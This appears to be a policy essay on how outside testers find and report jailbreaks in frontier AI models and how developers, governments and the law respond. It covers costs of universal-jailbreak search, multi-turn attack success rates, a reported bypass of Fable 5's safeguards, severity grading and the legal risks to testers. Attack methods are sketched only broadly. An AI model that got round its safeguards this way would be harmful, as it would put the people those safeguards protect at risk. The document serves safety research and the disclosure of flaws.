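Outside testers can easily find serious flaws in some released models. FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies in the week of 13 July 2026. Random search found only 18 of the 249 universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each, but it needed only about $58 to find one on Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 was also not clearly better than Grok 4.3. The ten biology jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3 were gone, but Grok 4.5 had similar or greater numbers of jailbreaks in the other four areas. The search found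 none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

Government testers have had more success against well-defended models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. In May 2026, The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. CybersecAsia, apparently describing the same finding, calls it a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

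FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have fixed AISI's jailbreak by then. But FAR.AI had also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. One team's failure to find a flaw is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that red-teamers with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

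Other tests have measured how often attacks succeed, rather than whether a single jailbreak works on nearly everything. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. The most effective type of attack worked on 5.0% of the requests with Fable 5, 8.5% with Opus 4.8 and 8.8% with Fable 5.1, the newer version of Fable. These rates are compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak on Fable 5, since a universal jailbreak must work on most requests in an area. The technology company Cisco tried attacks spread over several messages on 15 flagship models, with success rates from about 8% to 88%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The 88% was for a version of Grok with its reasoning mode off.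 Turning it on roughly halved the rate, so a tester who tried only one setting could badly misjudge the model.

It is much less clear that more reports would have removed these flaws. FAR.AI's techniques were mostly public already, and at $58 for a universal jailbreak, SpaceXAI could easily have found many such jailbreaks itself. Grok 4.5's weakness seems to come more from SpaceXAI failing to use available information than from lacking it.

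The case for a shortage of testing is stronger for well-defended models. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. As the required effort rises, fewer unpaid outsiders will put it in, although each flaw they find becomes more valuable to the developer. Developers also can't count on greater capability to make models resistant to jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, reports that capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. He attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards.

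### A report that drew an automated reply

The best-documented case of a report that seemed to have no effect is Barton-Cooper's email to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025. The company's bounty excluded problems with its models and directed people to a safety address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper found a serious flaw and reported it through the channel the company specified, but he had no way of knowing whether anyone had read the report. SpaceXAI may have read it and acted without replying, since newer Grok models resist that jailbreak much better. Even so, a tester who gets no reply can't tell when it is safe to publish and has little reason to report another flaw.

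Other researchers have also received little or no response. Two security researchers, Boucher and Anderson, told the makers of several commercial language systems about a flaw that affected them all. They got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time, according to Piao and colleagues. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting buttons in Google's products. The feedback button produced no acknowledgement, and neither button let them describe the jailbreak itself, as opposed to a particular bad answer.

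These few cases show that reports can fail at the last step, but not how often they do. People whose reports went smoothly have less reason to write about them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave are also campaigning for an independent body to handle reports.

### Plenty of jailbreaks in public

Jailbreaks are plentiful. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. Academics publish new attacks, and many jailbreakers post theirs on X, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge.

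Developers can read these posts too, so posting a jailbreak is one way to report it to them. Timm and colleagues adapted published prompts instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of the well-known ones.

Developers do receive some private reports. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks drawn from submissions to Anthropic's bounty, work by British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Most came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards.

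A shortage of usable private reports is more plausible than a general shortage of discoveries, which the evidence above makes hard to believe. A screenshot on X may leave out the full prompt, the model version and how often the attack works, so the developer has to reconstruct these details while others are already exploiting the flaw. Writing a report that meets a definite standard takes more work than posting a screenshot. In the bounty that produced the 113 reports, testers learned which of their answers had met the threshold and could resubmit each report once.

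Outside testers could still be finding too few flaws of particular kinds. A set of 62,000 harmful behaviours might include very few universal jailbreaks for the best-defended models, and those jailbreaks are the hardest flaws for a developer to find on its own.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists have a way to count animals they can't see. They catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 10 of the next 50 they catch have marks, then the original 100 were about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. This is capture-recapture, and in its simplest form the estimate is

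N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of animals in both.

The same calculation works for flaws if two teams test a model independently. Suppose one team finds 40 universal jailbreaks and the other finds 30. If 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 200, of which the teams have found 64. If 24 are the same, the estimated total is 50, of which they have found 46. A small overlap therefore suggests that many flaws remain to be found.

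The method could also measure what share of flaws developers hear about. If an outside team finds 40 flaws and the developer's records already contain 10 of them, the developer has probably heard about roughly a quarter of the flaws that such a team can find. Asking other testers about the remaining 30 would help show whether anyone had found them without reporting them.

The simple formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but they certainly aren't. If a model has 20 easy flaws that every team finds and 1,000 hard ones that each team has a 2% chance of finding, each team will find about 40, with about 20 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 78 instead of 1,020. FAR.AI's results suggest that this problem is real. Its random and expert-guided attacks did best against the same models in the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so different testers do tend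 to find the same weak points. The formula overestimates the total when teams specialise in different kinds of attack, because their findings overlap too little.

Software researchers have partial remedies. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses capture-recapture to predict the total number of bugs in software that a crowd is testing, and its models can allow for bugs that differ in difficulty and testers who differ in skill. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like a search for new species, includes an estimator that gives a lower bound:

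N ≥ S + Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

Here S is the number of distinct flaws found so far, Q₁ is the number found exactly once, and Q₂ is the number found exactly twice. If testers have found 50 flaws, 30 of them once and 10 twice, there are probably at least 95 in total. Because this estimate is a lower bound, it can show that many flaws remain but can't show that few do.

Nobody appears to have applied capture-recapture to jailbreaks. The nearest attempt is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026), which estimates how likely the next use of an AI system is to reveal a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. It builds on a 1953 method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. If 80 out of 1,000 sessions each showed a kind of failure that occurred only once,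 the chance that the next session will show a new kind is roughly 8%. Li and colleagues' version lets a developer recalculate the risk after every session and stop testing once it is low enough.

Researchers estimated the chance of a new kind of failure using real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies a similar estimate to machine-learning systems that interpret sensor data.

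Neither result applies directly to jailbreaks. Li and colleagues sample from ordinary use, or from a mix of tasks whose relation to ordinary use they know, whereas an attacker looks for an unusual request that works. Their estimate also gives trivial and catastrophic failures the same weight. They acknowledge that it can't rule out a very rare failure with enormous consequences.

A study of jailbreaks would need both teams to test the same version of a model, because even models trained in the same way are vulnerable to different jailbreaks. It would also need a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same flaw. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new only if the existing fixes would not prevent it, a rule that would suit developers.

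The records needed to answer this question probably exist already. The public bug trackers of the web browsers Chromium and Firefox mark duplicate reports, and *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* treats a duplicate from a different hunter as an independent rediscovery. An AI developer that runs a bounty also has to identify duplicates, if only to avoid paying twice. It could publish how many flaws were reported by one person, by two and by three without revealing how any of the jailbreaks work.

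## Why might a developer not want to receive reports?

If a developer published counts of the reports it received, customers, rivals and lawyers would learn how many flaws outsiders had found in its product. Even if a report stays private, staff have to check it, a court may later treat it as proof that the company knew of a danger, and fixing the flaw can make the model worse for paying customers.

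### Liability for what a developer knows

In the United States, people can sue a company for negligence if its failure to take reasonable care harms them. If a fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot and uses it to rob someone, the developer may argue that it could not have foreseen this. Courts increasingly accept that defence when a third party misuses a product, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). The defence is much weaker if the developer had already received a report describing that jailbreak.

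Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the threat of being sued for harm discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He thinks any rule that makes companies pay for the harm they cause will have this effect. This effect matters more for AI because much of the expertise needed to discover the risks is inside the companies.

In a hypothetical example, a jailbreak has a 10% chance of leading to $100 million of harm unless the developer spends $5 million to fix it. If the harm occurs, the chance that a court holds the developer liable is 20% if it had never heard of the jailbreak, and 80% if it had read a report and done nothing. The developer's expected damages are therefore $2 million if it never learns of the jailbreak and $8 million if it reads the report and doesn't act. Once it has read the report, the developer will pay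 for the fix, which also benefits society because it prevents $10 million of expected harm. But the developer would have saved $3 million by never reading the report.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle) points out that information about risk also benefits whoever holds it, because it helps to reduce the expected cost of accidents. In the example, the developer would want reports of any flaw it could fix for less than $2 million, but it may not want reports of flaws that cost more than that to fix.

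Ramakrishnan proposes that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that cause harm after failing to employ independent investigators or to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harmful incidents. If such a law multiplied the damages in the example by five, staying ignorant would cost the developer $10 million, so the developer would want to read the report.

A developer may also find it harder to claim ignorance than in the example. The tester keeps a copy of the report, and an automated reply like the one Barton-Cooper got from SpaceXAI proves that it arrived. A developer that wants to be able to say it never knew would do better to have no reporting address. But that could also count against it in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, so refusing jailbreak reports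 becomes riskier as more developers accept them.

There is little direct evidence that developers reason this way about reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and withdrew its support after a public backlash. That shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that this worry affects how it handles reports of flaws.

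A company's own publicity can add to the risk. Plaintiffs may cite its public statements about safety as evidence of the standard it should have met, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. A developer that has advertised strong safeguards therefore has more to fear from a report that they failed. Admitting in advance that some jailbreaks will succeed can also draw criticism. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Fable 5, and within days an official complained that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

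### How a report took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards because Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, Britain's AISI and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

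Amazon's researchers found their own bypass within two days of the release, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was worried about other companies' models too. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

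Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

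Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a fuller public account by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separated the public model from a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Officials also distrusted the company because a foreign organisation that they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos, over which they had threatened export controls weeks earlier. A source close to Anthropic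 told Axios that the company had revoked that access without needing a threat, and that it had not refused to deal with the jailbreak.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If the government recalled every model with such a flaw, the company warned, no developer could release anything new. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but helped to repair it, and that the researchers then turned the results into test scripts partly by hand. She considered this ordinary defensive work. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she says that Anthropic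 was not paying her. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but she says the colleagues who joined her had not read the report.

Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic measured what the bypass had produced, and its later tests were strong evidence that this was nothing special, because every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Officials were more worried about what else might get through, since the same guardrails restricted access to the full abilities of Mythos, and showing that one result was harmless couldn't settle that concern.

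The government's legal case was weaker than its technical one. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he identified no such use. It also questions whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter in which members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of its decision.

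Talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again and credited Anthropic with "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained the new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls after a review of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

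Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The classifier does stop the technique, but she was right to worry about defenders, because it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic was already deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety, and had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For example, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that when its author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, a classifier passed him to a weaker model.

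### What other developers and testers could learn from it

Because of a report about a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, its customers lost access to its best public model for about eighteen days. Other developers could reasonably conclude that reports are dangerous. But refusing to accept Amazon's report would not have protected Anthropic, because Jassy could still have made a phone call. It would have helped only if fewer people had looked for flaws, so the episode gives developers more reason to discourage testing than to ignore its results.

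A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved quickly to fix the flaw or pause access. If that is true, Anthropic's serious mistake was to argue about the flaw's severity first. It eventually made a fix it had thought unnecessary. But a developer that immediately blocks every minor bypass to be safe will keep making its model more irritating to use, and each new report will hurt it more.

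The case is also unusual. Officials said they did not regard other companies' models as threats to national security, because none had reached the level of Mythos. They were already at odds with Anthropic over military uses of its models. A developer with a weaker model and better relations with the US government could expect a report to cause far less trouble.

Testers may have learned that going to the government gets results. Amazon got a fix in under three weeks, while Barton-Cooper, who wrote only to the developer, got an automated reply. But a tester who just wants a fix may not want to be responsible for taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people. Even at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, staff joked that their company had "snitched", according to Herrera and Nolan. A lone researcher would be far more exposed. Anthropic also showed the Amazon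 report to an outside expert, who then disputed it in public, and not every tester would welcome that.

### Reasons for refusing jailbreak reports

Most developers put jailbreaks out of scope for reports. Piao and colleagues found four stated reasons for this: jailbreaks have no impact, there is no patch for them, they don't recur reliably, and they are expected behaviour.

The argument about impact makes more sense for ordinary software than for jailbreaks. A software bug that exposes another customer's messages hurts someone other than the person who triggers it, whereas a jailbreak's effect seems to stay in the user's own session. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers that exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes concentrate on problems such as stolen company data and access to other people's accounts. A rude poem from a jailbroken model harms nobody else, but instructions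 for a weapon can hurt other people long after the session has ended. Amazon's bypass affected only the session of whoever used it, yet the government treated it as a national security threat.

Google says that in-product reporting suits jailbreaks better than a disclosure programme, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. This pessimism has some theoretical support. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. But the proof doesn't rule out fixing a particular jailbreak. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique almost completely within weeks, even though the technique closely resembled legitimate work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In January 2026, according to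 CNAS, testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, although narrower ones still worked.

The complaint that a result does not recur reliably is harder to dismiss, because checking an erratic flaw takes many attempts. But a developer can fix a flaw that it can't trigger every time. It can measure how often the attack succeeds before and after the change, as Anthropic must have done to arrive at its 99%. Confirming that a flaw has become very rare takes the most work. To be 95% confident that an attack now succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 failed attempts in a row, though a computer can run most of them unattended.

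When a company calls a model's behaviour "expected", it is describing its own decision about what to allow, which it can change. Moussouris thought that Fable 5 had behaved exactly as it should, and Anthropic called the case borderline, but Anthropic then blocked the behaviour. A developer that turns away reports of expected behaviour won't hear from people who disagree with its decisions about what to allow.

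### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, so that developers and governments could at least argue in the same terms. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the assessor asks | What scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nothing beyond what is already available |
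| Breadth | For how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill turn the technique into an attack? | (No example in the text) |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret |

The sum determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack at level 4, and help with a database attack found in common tutorials at level 0, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

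A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores, so the same Log4Shell jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 gets level 0 today.

This rule would probably also have rated Amazon's finding 0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. The scale supports Anthropic's side of the dispute that led to it. The rule may still be right, because an attacker gains little from breaking into one model to get what another offers freely. But the result depends on which other models the assessor tries and how hard they try, and the assessor may work for the company whose model has the flaw.

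Keeping a technique secret lowers its score on discoverability. That is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but a tester who reports a jailbreak privately may get a lower grade than one who posts it online. If the grade determines how fast the developer responds, reporting privately could delay the fix.

Anthropic's scale also lets an assessor raise the level of a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, while other companies exclude jailbreaks because they can't patch them. Anthropic's approach makes more sense, because users are exposed for longer when a fix takes longer.

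Resilient Cyber compares a grading scale run by AI developers to one that software vendors might run for their own vulnerabilities, and recommends handing it to an independent standards group. CNAS would instead have government testers at CAISI and the National Security Agency take in reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on other companies' models and grade them. That would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the Fable 5 episode suggests that government should not make the judgement alone. In that case, officials acted against a company they had been quarrelling with for months, and did so before publishing any technical assessment. An independent grader would have to be free of pressure from both developers and government.

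Even a fair grade for a jailbreak technique leaves out how the damage depends on the system being attacked. The same technique might work on both a customer-service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's servers, but, as Resilient Cyber points out, the jailbroken chatbot can do far less damage.

### The cost of sorting reports

Someone has to check whether a report is true before grading it. Most of that effort is wasted when false reports outnumber real ones by 19 to one, as they did at curl before it stopped paying bounties in February 2026. Good reports take time too, and by October curl's maintainers were receiving many of them.

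False reports of jailbreaks can take even more work to reject, because one failed attempt proves little. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a reviewer will see it succeed after about ten attempts on average. To be 95% sure that a claimed jailbreak doesn't work that often, the reviewer needs 29 failures in a row. At curl's ratio, a reviewer would need roughly 560 attempts to confirm one flaw.

Running the attempts takes little work, but judging the answers may take much more. A model can confidently present a recipe for a weapon that would never work, and only a specialist can tell. Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain when an attacker would need expert knowledge to pick out the useful answers, so the reviewer needs that knowledge too. The company is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

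The cost of reviewing reports could be a good reason for a small start-up to keep jailbreaks out of scope or to pass reports to the company that supplies its model. It is a much less convincing reason for the largest developers. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion shortly before the Fable 5 episode, and a few more reviewers would cost it very little compared with eighteen days without its best public model.

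### Reasons to want reports

A developer that doesn't hear about a flaw from a tester may learn of it only after an attacker has used it to harm someone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members to jailbreak models, and that Russian cybercriminals already use jailbreaks. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a researcher may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market. If attackers are likely to find a flaw anyway, the main effect of refusing a report is that the developer learns of the flaw after they do.

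The law can also give a developer a reason to accept reports. Under a negligence rule, a developer that reads reports and fixes serious flaws has evidence that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives a company's lawyers an argument for good safety practices that they would not have if the company had to pay for every harm, however careful it was. He also cites studies in which the damage a lawsuit could do to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it could lose.

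Customers and governments can penalise a developer for looking careless. Within weeks of the suspension, Anthropic opened its public channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking, but its programme for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons stayed closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. If they are right, developers most want reports about the kind of flaw that last embarrassed them.

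A developer has little incentive to hear about harm that nobody traces back to its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a thief uses a chatbot to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. The developer is therefore unlikely to lose a lawsuit or a customer over the theft.

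## Do terms of service and the law deter outside testing?

The law gives developers some reason to avoid reading reports and testers some reason not to look for flaws. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to see what it will do could lose their account, be sued for breach of contract, or face a case under US copyright law or the main US law against computer misuse. Possessing a few kinds of output is itself a crime. Developers have repeatedly closed testers' accounts. Good-faith testers seem to face the other four consequences much less often, but any of them could be far more serious than losing an account.

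### Losing an account

Testers need an account to use most leading models, and the developer decides who has one. The developer's usage policy lists what users may not ask for, and its terms of service make that policy part of a contract. A tester who gets a model to write malware has usually broken both, and the developer can close the account without going to court.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, without warning or explanation, after he found that its images plagiarised existing work. Midjourney gave no refunds, so suspensions could soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and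 email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors. To protect the other researchers, the paper withholds the details of most of the suspensions, so nobody else can check them or work out how common suspensions were.

How much a tester loses from a ban depends on what else they use the account for. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of leading to a ban. A hobbyist who would lose a $200 subscription has an expected loss of $20. An academic whose other projects depend on the same account might lose $50,000 worth of work, for an expected loss of $5,000. A 1% chance of a $500,000 lawsuit has the same expected loss. Bans may therefore worry professional researchers more than the law does.

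### Being sued or prosecuted

Only the developer can sue a tester for breaking its terms, and it would normally have to show a loss to win much money. A jailbreak in the tester's own session does the developer little harm beyond embarrassment. Some companies threaten to sue anyway. In its 2023 terms, Midjourney told users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

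The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they are authorised to have. Federal prosecutors enforce it, and companies can also sue under it. A jailbreaker, though, types prompts into a system that the developer invites customers to use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A CFAA claim over an ordinary jailbreak therefore looks weak, although the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. A tester who opens a new account after a ban faces a greater legal risk, because the company has told them to stay out.

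When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research, which involved prompting its model, was hacking, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. OpenAI made this allegation in its own defense, not in a suit against a tester. Still, a researcher who uses unusual prompts to expose a flaw could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI would accuse them of hacking too.

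The US Justice Department reduced the risk of prosecution in 2022 by adopting a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

This definition probably doesn't cover every jailbreak. If a tester shows that hidden instructions can make an AI agent hand over another customer's files, that is a security flaw in the ordinary sense. If a tester gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, no computer's security has failed, although the result matters a great deal for safety. Getting it to tell racist jokes fits the definition even less well. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition to any behaviour that a usage policy forbids, but the department has not adopted their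 version.

This gap matters less than it seems, because a jailbreak that doesn't involve breaking into a computer system probably isn't a CFAA offence and so wouldn't need the policy's protection. The department's computer crime section also wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research on the safety of AI systems, so its lawyers seem unlikely to want to prosecute such research. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and the department can withdraw it.

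A developer's permission would not make it legal to generate some outputs. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, because many countries criminalize possessing them even if a computer generated them. A tester who asks an image model for one to check its safeguards could commit that crime if the model complies. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly requesting some kinds of content can be illegal in some jurisdictions, even for red-teaming, and that companies can waive only their own civil claims.

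Careful testers therefore leave such flaws alone. *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, a forum post whose author disclaims any expertise, rules out illegal images as a target for this reason. It adds that even publicly getting a model to tell racist jokes could get someone at an American university fired. The legal danger applies to only a few subjects, though. Testers can usually keep a chatbot's answers about hacking lawfully, but they may be unable to check an image generator for the flaw that matters most.

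### What the terms forbid

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most had terms that prohibited the kind of testing that finds jailbreaks. Three (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney) let users appeal a suspension, and only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they enforced their policies.

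At first, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised some researchers legal protection only for conventional security work, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after it saw a draft of the paper. Cohere already allowed deliberate attacks on its model if testers reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

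Several developers have since written the ban on jailbreaking into their terms explicitly. They differ mainly in who may be exempt:

- **Google:** its general terms of May 2024 listed jailbreaking and prompt injection as abuse, except within the company's own safety and bug testing programmes.
- **Anthropic:** its usage policy of September 2025 forbade bypassing guardrails to get harmful output without the company's prior authorisation.
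- **SpaceXAI:** its policy of January 2025 allowed only official red-teamers and other authorised people to get around safeguards.
- **OpenAI:** its 2024 terms of use forbade bypassing safety mitigations and made no exception in that clause, so a tester had to rely on the separate promise to researchers.
- **Meta:** its September 2024 policy for the Llama 3.2 models forbade circumventing safety measures, also without an exception for research.

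Meta's rule is the hardest to enforce. People can download Llama models and run them on their own computers, so Meta has no account to close and usually can't see what they ask.

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* said that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. The brief relies on the same review of seven companies, so it is not independent evidence that nothing had changed since that review. It also notes that many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A company that forbids unapproved jailbreaking has kept that promise only for the flaws it allows outsiders to look for.

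In 2026, Anthropic opened a public channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking, which suggests that it will tolerate some uninvited testing. But inviting reports doesn't by itself guarantee that the account used to produce a jailbreak won't be penalized by automated misuse detection.

### The petition for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It applies, for example, to breaking the encryption on a film disc, even if the person never makes an illegal copy. Copyright owners can sue under it, and a wilful violation for financial gain can be a crime. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption in 2023, when Jonathan Weiss asked for one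 to let people study bias in generative AI models.

The bounty platform HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, soon supported the request and wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. They pointed out that the security exemption might not protect a tester who made a model discriminate by race, since that isn't obviously a security flaw. A group of academics, several of whom had worked on the review of seven developers, joined them.

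In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), supporters of an exemption for AI testing described three kinds of technical barrier: accounts that a company can revoke, limits on how many prompts a user can send, and filters that block certain requests or answers. Testers often get past the filters by adding text to a prompt, which might legally count as bypassing a digital lock. Supporters also argued that testing was fair use of any copyrighted software involved, because it copied little or nothing and produced new information about how the software behaved.

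The opponents included an association of app makers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They worried that the exemption would cover far more than chatbots, since manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players. A lawyer for a group of creative industries said it could reach "any computer under the sun." A better objection was that the supporters hadn't identified a lock that testers needed to break. The opponents said the real obstacle was the terms of use, which the Copyright Office had no power to change. They also said Congress should decide how to regulate such a new technology.

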